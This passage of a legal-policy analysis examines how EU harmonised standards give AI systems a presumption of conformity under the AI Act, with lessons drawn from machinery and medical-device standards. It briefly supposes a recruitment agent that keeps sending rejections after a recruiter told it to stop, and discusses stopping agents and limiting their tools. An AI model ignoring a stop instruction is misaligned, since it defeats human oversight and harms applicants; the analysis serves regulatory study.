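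A more basic objection, which transparency would not answer, is that private committees should not make value judgments about fundamental rights. Suppose recruitment software rejects older applicants more often than younger ones with the same qualifications. Engineers can measure the difference and estimate the cost of reducing it, but they are not trained to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. When she opened her inquiry, Anjinho recognised that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

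The European Commission's first answer is that it considers active participation by companies reasonable, because turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the result. This is convincing for questions such as how to test a model's error rate, but a lawyer from an equality body may have more relevant expertise than a software engineer on which error rate is fair. ANEC has tried to supply some of this knowledge with a checklist, presented in October 2025, for judging whether AI standards protect consumers and fundamental rights.

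The Commission also points to its own assessment of a standard before citing it. Its reviewers use a checklist to check whether the standard is consistent with EU law, clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, and based on reproducible tests. These criteria should catch a vague clause, but a clause that clearly and measurably tolerates too much discrimination could meet the criteria on clarity and testing. The reviewers must also judge whether the standard guarantees the protection that the AI Act requires. The Act gives no number to compare such a clause with, so Commission officials would have to make the value judgment themselves.

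That would at least put a public institution in charge. Parliament and member states can also object after the Commission has cited a standard, although the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Ombudsman was right to treat this review as a real safeguard. It would be stronger if the Commission published its reasons for accepting the value judgments in each standard, so that Parliament and the public could challenge those reasons.

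Harmonised standards are voluntary, which defenders of the system can cite in its favour. A provider can choose another way to comply, but a job applicant rejected by the provider's software has no such choice. Even the provider's freedom may be limited. The European Ombudsman notes that following harmonised standards can, in practice, be the only way for companies to show that their products comply.

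Value judgments left out of standards could still be made by companies rather than public bodies. If the bias standard set no limit on unequal rejection rates, the provider would choose one in its own test plan. The choice would move from a committee that includes ANEC and ETUC to a company that may consult neither. For elected or public bodies to decide, legislators would have to write the limit into law or the Commission would have to issue common specifications. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate and might issue guidance in the meantime.

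The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new law on standardisation would address part of the problem. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law would strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add requirements on transparency and accountability. The new duties will probably come too late for most of the drafts JTC 21 is writing now.

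## What the presumption of conformity does in law

Article 40(1) of the AI Act gives a standard its legal effect once the Commission has cited it. A high-risk system that conforms to all or part of a cited standard is presumed to meet the essential requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15), "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

A provider that follows only some clauses of a harmonised standard still has the presumption of conformity for the requirements those clauses cover. For example, a company selling an agent that finds and ranks job applicants could follow a future standard's clauses on logging but design its own method of human oversight. It would have the presumption for logging, but would have to prove for itself that a recruiter can supervise the agent.

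A provider that follows every clause of a standard is presumed to conform only with the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *OJEU Citation EC Checklist*, which sets out the checks before citation, limits the presumption to requirements "actually covered". For example, a standard on accuracy might test single answers but not how errors build up when an agent takes twenty steps. The agent's provider would then have no presumption for the accuracy of the whole task, whatever the standard's title.

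### Who has to prove what

When a system has the presumption of conformity, a market surveillance authority has to disprove its compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Otherwise, the provider must be able to demonstrate compliance to the authority. The standards specialist Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the presumption is rebuttable.

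An authority could challenge the presumption in several ways. It could argue that the provider did not follow the standard, in which case the presumption never arose, so the provider still needs records showing that it followed the standard. The authority could also argue that the standard does not cover the requirement in dispute. Or it could accept that the provider followed the standard and that the standard covers the requirement, but produce evidence that the system still does not meet the requirement, such as a test in which a recruitment agent kept sending rejections after a recruiter had told it to stop.

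That last kind of evidence is easiest to find where the law requires something definite, such as a stop function, which either works or doesn't. Article 15 requires only "appropriate" accuracy, and the standard will probably give a method for choosing a threshold without setting one. The presumption therefore protects providers most where the Act is vaguest, because an authority that thought a provider's error rate too high would have to explain why the result was inappropriate although the provider had followed the accepted procedure.

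A provider that applies none of the cited standards must document more. Under point 7 of Annex IV, the technical documentation must list the cited standards that the provider applied in full or in part. If it applied none, the documentation must describe in detail the solutions it adopted to meet Section 2 and list any other relevant standards and specifications it used. Under Article 17, the quality management system must set out how the provider will comply wherever it does not apply the cited standards in full or they do not cover all the relevant requirements.

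The enquiry draft of EN 18286, in the sample from iTeh Standards, gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors. The company developed its own solution, based on an in-depth risk assessment of that use. This is lawful, but the company has to justify its solution from first principles, and an authority has to assess an argument it has not seen before. For now, every provider is in this position on the Section 2 requirements.

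Since the 2026 amendment, Article 42 of the AI Act has referred to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets its conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, whether or not it follows any AI standards.

### What EN 18286 covers

A provider can consult a standard's Annex ZA to find out how far the presumption of conformity extends. In EN 18286, this annex relates the standard to the AI Act requirements it is "aimed to" cover. The wording is cautious because drafters can only state an aim, and the Commission decides whether they achieved it.

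Article 17(1) lists thirteen things that a quality management system must include, and the clauses of the October 2025 draft follow that list closely. The table matches the clauses to the list by subject, but Annex ZA to the cited version determines which legal requirements the standard covers.

| Article 17(1) | What the provider must have | Clauses of the draft on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
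| (a) | A strategy for regulatory compliance, including modifications | 4.4, 9.3 |
| (b), (c) | Procedures for design, development and quality control | 8.3 |
| (d) | Testing and validation procedures | 8.4 |
| (e) | Technical specifications, and other means where standards fall short | 4.4.3 |
| (f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| (g) | The risk management system required by Article 9 | 8.1 |
| (h) | Post-market monitoring | 9.4 |
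| (i) | Reporting of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | 7.3 |
| (k) | Record-keeping | 4.5 |
| (l) | Resources, including security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| (m) | Responsibilities of managers and staff | 5.3 |

A clause in the standard can match a legal requirement without covering all of it. For example, point (a) requires the strategy to include the conformity assessment procedure, but clause 4.4.1 of the draft does not list that procedure among the five things the strategy must contain. The Commission's request, M/613, treats conformity assessment as a separate area of work, so a provider should check Annex ZA before relying on the standard for this point.

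Point (g) is more misleading. EN 18286 can help a company organise its risk management, but it gives no presumption that the resulting system satisfies Article 9.

The same is true of data and testing. Following clause 8.5 helps a provider show that it has the data management procedures Article 17 requires, but not that its data meet the quality criteria in Article 10. If the recruitment company had an exemplary quality management system but its agent discriminated against older applicants, EN 18286 would give the company no presumption that the agent complies with the Act.

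### A presumption for the wrong section

Article 40(1) refers to the requirements in Section 2, but Article 17, on quality management, is in Section 3. Read literally, Article 40(1) gives a provider no presumption of conformity with Article 17, even though EN 18286 was written to support that article.

The supporting documents do not resolve the problem. A recital in the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, but the same request asks for a standard on quality management, which those articles do not cover. The draft of EN 18286 places the essential requirements in Section 2 of the Act, yet the title of its Annex ZA calls the requirements the standard aims to cover "essential requirements".

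There are good arguments for reading the Act more generously. The Commission may cite a standard only if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission cited EN 18286 in a decision that Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists as concerning high-risk AI systems. Citation would achieve little if no presumption followed. The legislators also seem to have assumed that a presumption could follow, because the subparagraph they added to Article 40(2) in July 2026 calls for standards that facilitate joint compliance and "presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3.

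But that subparagraph sets out what the Commission must request from the standards bodies. It does not give systems or providers a presumption of conformity, and the European Union left Article 40(1) unchanged when it amended Article 40(2). The omission is probably a drafting mistake, and a court could correct it by reading the two paragraphs together. The court could instead hold that legislators could easily have extended the presumption to Section 3 if they had wanted to.

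In practice, the uncertainty should rarely matter. An authority that wanted to challenge a provider's quality management would have to explain why it rejected a standard that the Commission had checked against the Act. A provider facing a fine under Article 17 would still have strong evidence in its favour, but its lawyers should not assume that the burden of proof has shifted.

### How standards change the conformity assessment

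Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment under Article 43. For most uses in Annex III, including employment, education and credit, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against Section 2, then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

The provider of the recruitment agent would follow this route whether it applied every relevant standard or none. No outside body needs to read its file before the sale, so the presumption matters mainly afterwards, if an authority asks for the file. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, and standards could then matter more in the initial check.

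The rules differ for the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, which covers remote identification of people, categorisation by sensitive characteristics and emotion recognition, where the law allows them. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications can choose between assessing itself and using a notified body, as Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* sets out. If it applies only part of the standard, it must use a notified body, even though partial use earns a partial presumption of conformity under Article 40(1).

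*Article 43*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires a notified body where neither the standards nor common specifications are available. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body must assess the restricted part. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

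If the remaining standards are still missing on 2 December 2027, new biometric systems will by default need assessment by a notified body. That would be the cautious result, but it would give notified bodies more work just as the assessment system is getting started.

### The amended rule for regulated products

Providers of AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices follow the assessment procedure in the law on that product. The amended Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements in Section 2 part of that assessment and adds a check of their quality management under Article 17. The product law's procedure still applies if the product also falls under Annex III. Machinery now has its own arrangement.

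Some product laws, including EU toy law, let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements. A toy maker that adds a high-risk AI component keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Section 2. If one requirement, such as human oversight, is not covered, the toy maker loses the option. EN 18286 does not count towards this coverage, because it deals with Article 17, which is outside Section 2.

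The July 2026 amendment also states that manufacturers need not choose outside assessment merely because their product contains a high-risk AI component. The legislators kept the condition about standards in the same paragraph, so the more natural reading is that the toy maker can still assess itself if it meets that condition for the AI as well as for the toy. Read alone, the statement about outside assessment might seem to allow self-assessment without any AI standards. Nobody can meet the condition for the AI yet because the set of standards is incomplete. The rules for these products apply from 2 August 2028, which leaves less than two years to complete it.

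The amendment is meant to prevent a shortage of notified bodies for cases where one is necessary. Bodies that already assess products under the existing laws may also assess the AI in those products, provided the authorities have checked the bodies' independence, competence and resources. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### Formal objections to a standard

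Article 11 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 sets the procedure for a member state or the European Parliament to object to a cited standard. The objection must include a detailed explanation, and the Commission consults member states' representatives or other experts before it decides what happens to the citation. They can use the same procedure to object before a standard is cited, when the Commission can still refuse to cite it.

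Consumer groups, companies and rejected job applicants cannot lodge a formal objection themselves and have to persuade a government or Parliament to do it. They can, however, complain to a market surveillance authority about a particular AI system under Article 85 of the AI Act, and that complaint may lead to the same procedure.

The steps are in Articles 79 to 81, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the July amendments. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most. If the provider does too little, the authority itself restricts or withdraws the system and notifies the Commission and the other member states.

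The authority must state in that notification whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard caused the non-compliance. Its measure stands if nobody objects within three months. If another member state objects, or the Commission thinks the measure is contrary to EU law, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide. If the Commission upholds the measure and shortcomings in the standard caused the non-compliance, it must start the Article 11 procedure.

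A provider that followed the faulty standard still has to fix its product, because the presumption only meant that someone else had to prove the fault, and the authority has done so. Good faith might reduce a fine, but it would not keep the system on the market. If the Commission withdrew the citation, other providers that used the standard would lose the presumption. Their systems would not become unlawful as a result, but the providers would have to show compliance in another way.

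### Compliant systems that still present a risk

Article 82 goes further, because it applies even to high-risk systems that comply with the AI Act. If such a system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the provider or another responsible company to remove the risk. Before doing so, it must evaluate the system and consult the national body that protects the rights concerned.

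If most large employers in a region use the same AI recruitment agent, someone it misjudges once may be misjudged by all of them and could be shut out of work across the region. This could happen even if each employer supervises the agent properly and its error rate is within the limits the provider justified. An authority could therefore see a risk to fundamental rights even if the individual product meets every requirement.

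The provider would have to correct every affected system it had made available in the EU, not just those in the country that acted. The Commission then reviews the national measure and can propose a different one. Article 82 itself contains no fine, which makes sense because the provider has broken no rule.

Article 82 is the clearest sign that a provider can be made to change a harmful product even if it has followed the standards and the law. The article is hard to use in practice because an authority has to notice a risk that the provider's own documentation may not reveal, then justify an order against a company that did everything the Act required. Authorities may prefer to look for a breach, since an order based on one is easier to defend.

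### Harmonised standards in court

A dispute over crushed stone led the EU's Court of Justice to decide what kind of legal text a harmonised standard is. A builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought the stone from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite made the stone swell, which cracked the floors and ceilings. The builder paid for the repairs and sued Irish Asphalt. A harmonised standard covered this kind of stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how far the standard mattered.

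In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), decided in October 2016, the Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard at issue because the standard formed part of EU law. Although a private body had written the standard and compliance was voluntary, the Commission had requested it, supervised its drafting and published its reference, and a product's conformity with it triggered a presumption laid down in EU legislation.

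The Court also held that this presumption did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone was of merchantable quality under Irish sales law, because the presumption existed to let products move freely between member states.

The judgment has two consequences for AI. If a provider and an authority disagree about a clause in EN 18286, a national court can ask the Court of Justice what it means, so JTC 21 does not have final authority over the meaning of its own text. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system can also sue the seller for breach of contract even if the system follows every cited standard, so a careful buyer would specify the performance it needs in the contract.

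If standards are part of the law, people have a strong claim to read them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the texts. The General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

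The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in March 2024 (C-588/21 P) and annulled the Commission's refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people must be able to find out what the law requires of products and whether a product meets those requirements. The ruling concerns what the Commission must release on request. The Court did not decide whether standards can have copyright protection or order the standards bodies to stop selling them.

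By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to know what EN 18286 requires of a provider should be able to request the cited text from the Commission. Access is more contentious for standards that began at international level. In late 2024, ISO and IEC sued the Commission in the General Court over access to their texts. The case could affect free access to the standards on logging and on testing language systems, because JTC 21 shares those projects with ISO and IEC.

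### Liability when a product causes harm

The revised Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and treats AI providers as manufacturers. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they were not negligent.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but a court will presume the defect if they show that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Many of the AI Act's requirements should count as mandatory safety requirements once they apply, but a clause in a harmonised standard should not, because standards are voluntary and departing from one is not in itself a breach.

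Following a cited standard helps the provider here, but how much is unclear. The provider can argue that the court should presume compliance with the AI Act unless the claimant disproves it. *James Elliott* weighs against this argument, though that case concerned national sales law, and product liability is now harmonised EU law. A provider that won this argument could still lose the case, because the court must also ask what safety people are entitled to expect, and a product that meets every regulatory requirement can fall short of that.

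The directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements. A provider might claim this defence because the Court has called harmonised standards part of EU law. The claim would probably fail, because no law required the provider to use the standard and the provider could have chosen a safer solution.

People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. A patient hurt by an AI-controlled device could therefore claim, but a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejected could not, because discrimination and purely financial loss do not count as damage on their own. The applicant would have to rely on equality law. Once the applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that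 there was none, whichever standards the agent's provider followed.

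## What machinery standards show

Machinery manufacturers have worked with EU harmonised standards since the 1990s. These standards are detailed enough to specify a maximum hourly failure rate for the system that stops a dangerous movement. That figure depends on knowing how components wear out and break, but AI agents fail in other ways.

### Three layers of standards

Machinery standards come in three types. Type A standards set out principles for all machines. The main one is EN ISO 12100, on risk assessment and safe design. Type B standards each cover a safety topic common to many machines, such as guards or emergency stops. EN ISO 13849-1, for example, covers the parts of a control system that protect people. Type C standards each cover one kind of machine, such as wood chippers. The European Union's official list of cited machinery standards (2021) gives the type of each one.

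A type C standard is the most useful to a manufacturer because its drafters have already identified the hazards of a particular type of machine and chosen measures against them.

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019), a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, points out that even when a type C standard exists for a machine, the manufacturer must still define the machine's purpose and identify its hazards, because it may have a feature that the standard's drafters did not foresee. If it does, or if no type C standard exists, the manufacturer must use the type A and type B standards to work out how to reduce the risks.

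### Design first, warnings last

Under EN ISO 12100, the manufacturer first sets the machine's limits: the space it needs, its expected life, its intended use and the ways people might foreseeably misuse it, including by defeating its safeguards. It then looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from setting up to cleaning and repair. It estimates each risk as if the machine had no protection yet. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must reduce it in a fixed order:

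1. Design the machine so that the hazard disappears or becomes smaller.
2. Add guards or protective devices against the risks that remain.
3. Warn users about any risk still left, and tell them what training or protective equipment they need.

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), imposes the same order. The regulation replaces an older directive in January 2027. According to Hauke and colleagues, a manufacturer may rely on instructions only in exceptional cases, when technical protection is not possible at a reasonable cost.

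Hauke and colleagues apply the method to a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. The operator lines up the stack by hand under a hydraulic knife, and a bar clamps the paper before the knife falls. The designer cannot remove the main hazard, the falling knife, because a weaker knife would not cut and the operator has to reach under it. Someone could also cut a hand on the knife while it is at rest, which is a smaller hazard. The designer can remove this one by linking the knife to the clamping bar, so that the bar covers the blade when the blade is at the top.

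The guillotine needs protective devices for its moving knife. The operator has to use a two-hand control, which keeps both hands away from the knife during the cut. A light curtain, which detects when something interrupts its beams, stops the cut if a second person reaches in.

### From a hazard to a failure rate

EN ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by reliability, on a scale of five performance levels from a to e, because a safeguard such as a light curtain is no help if its electronics fail just as someone reaches in. The designer determines the level a function needs from three factors: how severe the injury would be (slight and normally reversible, or serious), how much people are exposed to the hazard (rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods), and whether they could avoid it (at least under some conditions, or hardly ever).

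| Required level | Hazard | Permitted dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| a | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| b | Slight injury, and either frequent exposure or little chance of avoiding it | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| c | Slight injury with both, or serious injury with neither | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| d | Serious injury, and either frequent exposure or little chance of avoiding it | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
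| e | Serious injury with both | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The guillotine's knife can amputate a hand, which counts as a serious injury. The operator reaches under it in every work cycle, much more often than the standard's threshold of once every 15 minutes. The knife also falls too fast for anyone to pull a hand away. The two-hand control and the light curtain therefore need performance level e, which permits less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours.

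If 1,000 guillotines ran continuously for a year, on average fewer than one would lose a given safety function. Even if one did, nobody would be hurt unless a hand was under the knife as it came down.

The standard lets a designer go down one level if a hazardous event is unlikely, for example because similar machines have few accidents. Similar guillotines have few accidents, but they already use level e. Their record is evidence that level e is enough, but it doesn't show whether level d would be, so Hauke and colleagues keep the higher level.

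### The assumptions behind the number

A manufacturer would have to run a single machine for more than 1,000 years to observe such a low rate, so designers calculate it from component data. If a component fails at a constant rate, that rate is one divided by its mean time to dangerous failure. For a control with a single chain of components, or channel, the standard caps the mean time at 100 years, or 876,000 hours. The lowest rate a designer can claim for such a control is therefore about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is only good enough for level c.

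To reach level e, the guillotine has two channels that monitor each other, and either can stop the knife if the other fails. The control should also detect a fault in one channel before the next time someone needs the protection. The operator would then lose protection only if both channels failed within a short period.

This calculation depends on several assumptions about the components:

- They fail at a constant rate for 20 years, so the user must replace parts that wear out sooner.
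- The manufacturer or a database can supply realistic failure data. If the data do not separate dangerous failures from harmless ones, designers generally assume that half are dangerous.
- Designers can leave out some faults because they are extremely improbable, such as certain short circuits, if they can justify doing so.
- The two channels rarely fail from the same cause, such as overheating or a surge in the power supply.

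The last assumption matters most for level e. A design must score at least 65 of 100 points on the standard's checklist of measures against shared causes, such as physically separating the channels and using different technology in each. The standard's simplified method then assumes that shared causes account for 2% of a channel's dangerous failures. According to Hauke and colleagues, a share of 10% or more would cancel almost all the benefit of the second channel.

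ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report, offers more flexible formulas, including for machines used for more or less than 20 years. The formulas still assume constant failure rates, and the report's draft tells users to check that this holds for their own system.

EN ISO 13849-1 gives no failure rate for design mistakes or software errors. Unlike a worn relay, a programming error stays in every copy of the machine until someone corrects it. The standard deals with such errors through written specifications, programming rules, reviews and tests. A guillotine with reliable components could still be dangerous if its software were wrong, and the calculated failure rate would not show it.

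### A standard that left operators at risk

In July 2012, France lodged a formal objection to EN 13525, the type C standard for wood chippers. France argued that the standard's clauses on stopping the infeed and on the hazards of the moving parts did not properly address the risk that an operator who was caught and pulled in might not be able to reach the emergency stop.

The *Commission Implementing Decision* (2014) upheld the objection. It found that machines built to the standard presented major risks to operators and other people, and that fatal accidents had already happened. The European Commission withdrew the citation on 17 December 2014, 29 months after France objected. Until then, manufacturers could use the standard to claim a presumption of conformity.

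The Commission can also restrict a citation, as it did in 2015 with EN 474-1, a standard for earth-moving machinery (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1813*, 2021). The restriction removed the presumption of conformity for particular safety requirements, but manufacturers could still rely on the rest of the standard.

The wood chipper case shows that the procedure can correct a dangerous standard but can be slow even when people have died. A faulty AI standard could be harder to detect. A fatal accident prompts an investigation, while an applicant whom a recruitment agent rejects unfairly may never learn why. To show that a standard on bias was at fault, a government might have to compare thousands of decisions from several products.

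### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment by a notified body for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example would be a camera system that stops a robot arm when it recognises a person nearby and that keeps learning in the factory. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, assess the manufacturer's full quality assurance system, or check every unit. If the learning system is built into a machine, the rule applies only to that system.

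The manufacturer of an ordinary light curtain can carry out the conformity assessment itself if it follows cited standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A self-evolving component needs an outside assessment, however many standards its manufacturer follows.

The European Union reserves this strictest treatment for products with a serious potential risk that also meet at least one of four conditions: standards are missing, serious accidents keep happening, manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, or methods of assessing the risk are uncertain. For machine learning, the condition is most likely missing standards or uncertain methods, though the regulation does not specify which applies. *Chapter 4. Standards and presumption of conformity*, by the testing company Intertek, lists AI among the subjects of key machinery standards still in development.

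The regulation also does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, argues that the term can include models that stop learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. This reading is probably too broad, since the regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, which suggests changes after sale. But a model that no longer learns can still fail to recognise a person in unusual clothing, so a cautious manufacturer might choose outside assessment anyway.

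Self-evolving machines designed to work with some autonomy must also act only within their "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to show this data to an authority for a year. Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

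### The 2026 amendment

Under the original AI Act, the manufacturer of a robot with high-risk AI would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I because the two laws might overlap and it wanted simpler rules for the sector. Most of the Act does not apply directly to the sectors listed in Section B, and each sector's own law has to deal with AI instead.

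The Commission must add the AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers that Parliament and the Council have given it. Either institution can block them. The acts must reflect Section 2 of the AI Act and its articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act.

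*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that the legislators' stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them. It adds that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

Most AI in machinery will fall outside these requirements. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 EM*, an explanatory memorandum, AI in a machine is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component and the product must already undergo outside assessment. For example, software that only plans a warehouse robot's routes to save time would not be high-risk. The meaning of "self-evolving" could therefore affect whether the new AI requirements apply, as well as the choice of assessor. If a camera system that no longer learns can avoid outside assessment, its manufacturer might argue that it is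 exempt from those requirements too.

Standards written for AI in machinery may not be ready in time, so the amendment adds a temporary rule. Under the new Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk AI system that follows either standards cited under the AI Act or common specifications under that Act is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI. The presumption lasts until machinery law has its own cited standards or common specifications for high-risk AI. The article does not make clear whether a first machinery standard that covered only logging, for example, would end the presumption for all the other requirements too.

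EN 18286, on quality management, is the only AI standard that manufacturers could use under this rule so far. Once the delegated acts apply, a robot manufacturer could have a stronger claim to a presumption of conformity for its quality management than the provider of a recruitment agent has. The AI Act's own presumption, read literally, does not cover quality management. But the delegated acts must add quality management to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and Article 20(10) refers to that annex.

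### What carries over to software agents

The order of measures is the easiest part to apply to agents. For an agent that screens job applicants, the safest design gives it no way to send rejections. If customers need that function, the developer can add a guard, such as separate software that holds every rejection until a recruiter approves it. A note in the instructions asking recruiters to check the agent's work should come last, because busy recruiters may ignore it.

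An agent can also have a defined task space, made up of the tools, accounts and data it may use. The provider should enforce these limits outside the model, much as machine designers prevent a machine's other software from changing its safety software. The limits are harder to set for an agent, though. A fence protects everyone outside it from a robot arm, but an agent that is allowed to send emails can leak confidential data in an email that looks normal.

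The requirements for emergency stops on machinery carry over only partly to AI agents. The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. It must also stop connected equipment if leaving that equipment running would be dangerous. For an agent, this last requirement would mean stopping any other agents or scheduled tasks it had started. But while cutting the power makes many machines safe, an agent stopped halfway through its work may already have caused harm, for example by sending rejections to the wrong people.

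The calculated failure rate used for machinery does not apply to AI agents. A language model does not wear out like a relay, and its mistakes are closer to the design and software errors for which EN ISO 13849-1 gives no rate. How often an agent goes wrong depends on the tasks it receives and on whether someone is trying to mislead it, so a provider cannot assume that an error rate measured in tests will stay the same when the agent's work changes.

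Adding a second agent to check the first does not solve this problem if both use the same model, because they may misread a CV in the same way. Hauke and colleagues similarly warn machine designers that two components from different manufacturers can contain the same software. A provider that buys a checking agent from another company should therefore find out which model the agent runs on.

AI also lacks an equivalent of type C standards. JTC 21's main drafts cover topics such as data and human oversight for all high-risk systems, which makes them most like type B standards. None sets out the typical hazards of a recruitment agent and the measures that work against each. Drafters of machinery standards can learn from years of accidents with machines that change slowly, while agents are new and change quickly. The drafters of a standard for recruitment agents would also have to decide how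 serious an unfair rejection is, because a scale based on whether injuries heal would not apply.

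## What medical-device standards show

Medical devices are a closer comparison for AI agents than machinery, because some devices consist entirely of software and device law already deals with software that changes after sale. Manufacturers also rely heavily on standards that, like EN 18286, prescribe how a company works. The main law is Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced two directives from the 1990s and has applied since 26 May 2021.

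### Three standards for one device

A company that makes an insulin pump with dose-calculating software would normally use three standards together. EN ISO 13485, on quality management, requires written procedures for design, purchasing, production and complaints. EN ISO 14971, on risk management, requires the company to identify hazards such as an overdose, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reduce the risk, and check whether the measures work. EN 62304 covers the development and maintenance of the software.

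EN 62304 sorts software into three safety classes. A failure in class A software cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of injury, class B covers non-serious injuries, and class C covers serious injury or death. The pump's software would be in class C unless something outside it, such as a mechanical limit on the dose, made a fatal overdose sufficiently unlikely. In class C, the company would have to document the detailed design of each software unit and test the unit. When assigning the class, the company must assume that the software will fail. Machinery designers calculate how often a relay fails, but EN 62304 does not require a failure rate for software.

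The standard also has rules for software that the company did not develop under its own procedures and has no development records for. For classes B and C, the company must specify what it needs this software to do and check the supplier's published list of known faults. A general-purpose AI model inside a device would probably fall under these rules, although a list of known faults is much less informative for a language model than for a database.

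EN 62304 requires the company to apply ISO 14971 and to have a quality management system, for which ISO 13485 is the usual choice. If a user reports an overdose, the complaints procedure brings the report to the people responsible for risk management. They reassess the hazard, and the developers correct and retest the software. None of the three standards specifies how accurate the dose must be. The company has to find that in standards for infusion pumps and in clinical evidence.

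### The dispute over risk and cost

The 2007 edition of the international standard ISO 14971 let manufacturers consider cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk, but the EU's device directives required them to reduce risks "as far as possible". In November 2010 the Commission formally objected to several harmonised standards, including the European edition of ISO 14971. According to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), a broad majority had voted a month earlier to keep the international text as it was.

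CEN responded with a new European edition, EN ISO 14971:2012. Only the foreword and the annexes on the standard's relationship to EU law changed, as BSI's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* explains. SIST (2012), Slovenia's standards body, published the edition with a new Annex ZA that lists seven "content deviations" from the main device directive:

| Subject | ISO 14971:2007 | The directive, according to Annex ZA |
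|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may disregard them | The manufacturer must reduce them and weigh them with all the others |
| Acceptable risk | The manufacturer sets the threshold | No threshold applies until the manufacturer has reduced all risks and weighed them against the benefit |
| Cost | Risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which can include cost | Risks must be as low as possible, whatever the cost |
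| Weighing risk against benefit | Necessary only if a risk stays above the threshold | Always necessary, for each risk and for all risks together |
| Protective measures | The manufacturer may stop when the risk is acceptable | The manufacturer must use every type of measure that improves safety |
| Safe design | The term has no definition | It includes safe construction |
| Information for users | It counts as a way to reduce risk | It does not reduce the remaining risk |

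Suppose a second sensor would prevent a few serious overdoses but make an insulin pump much more expensive. Under the 2007 standard, its manufacturer could argue that the sensor was not reasonably practicable, but Annex ZA ruled that argument out. A manufacturer that left the sensor out because of its price would therefore have followed the standard but would have no presumption of conformity on this point.

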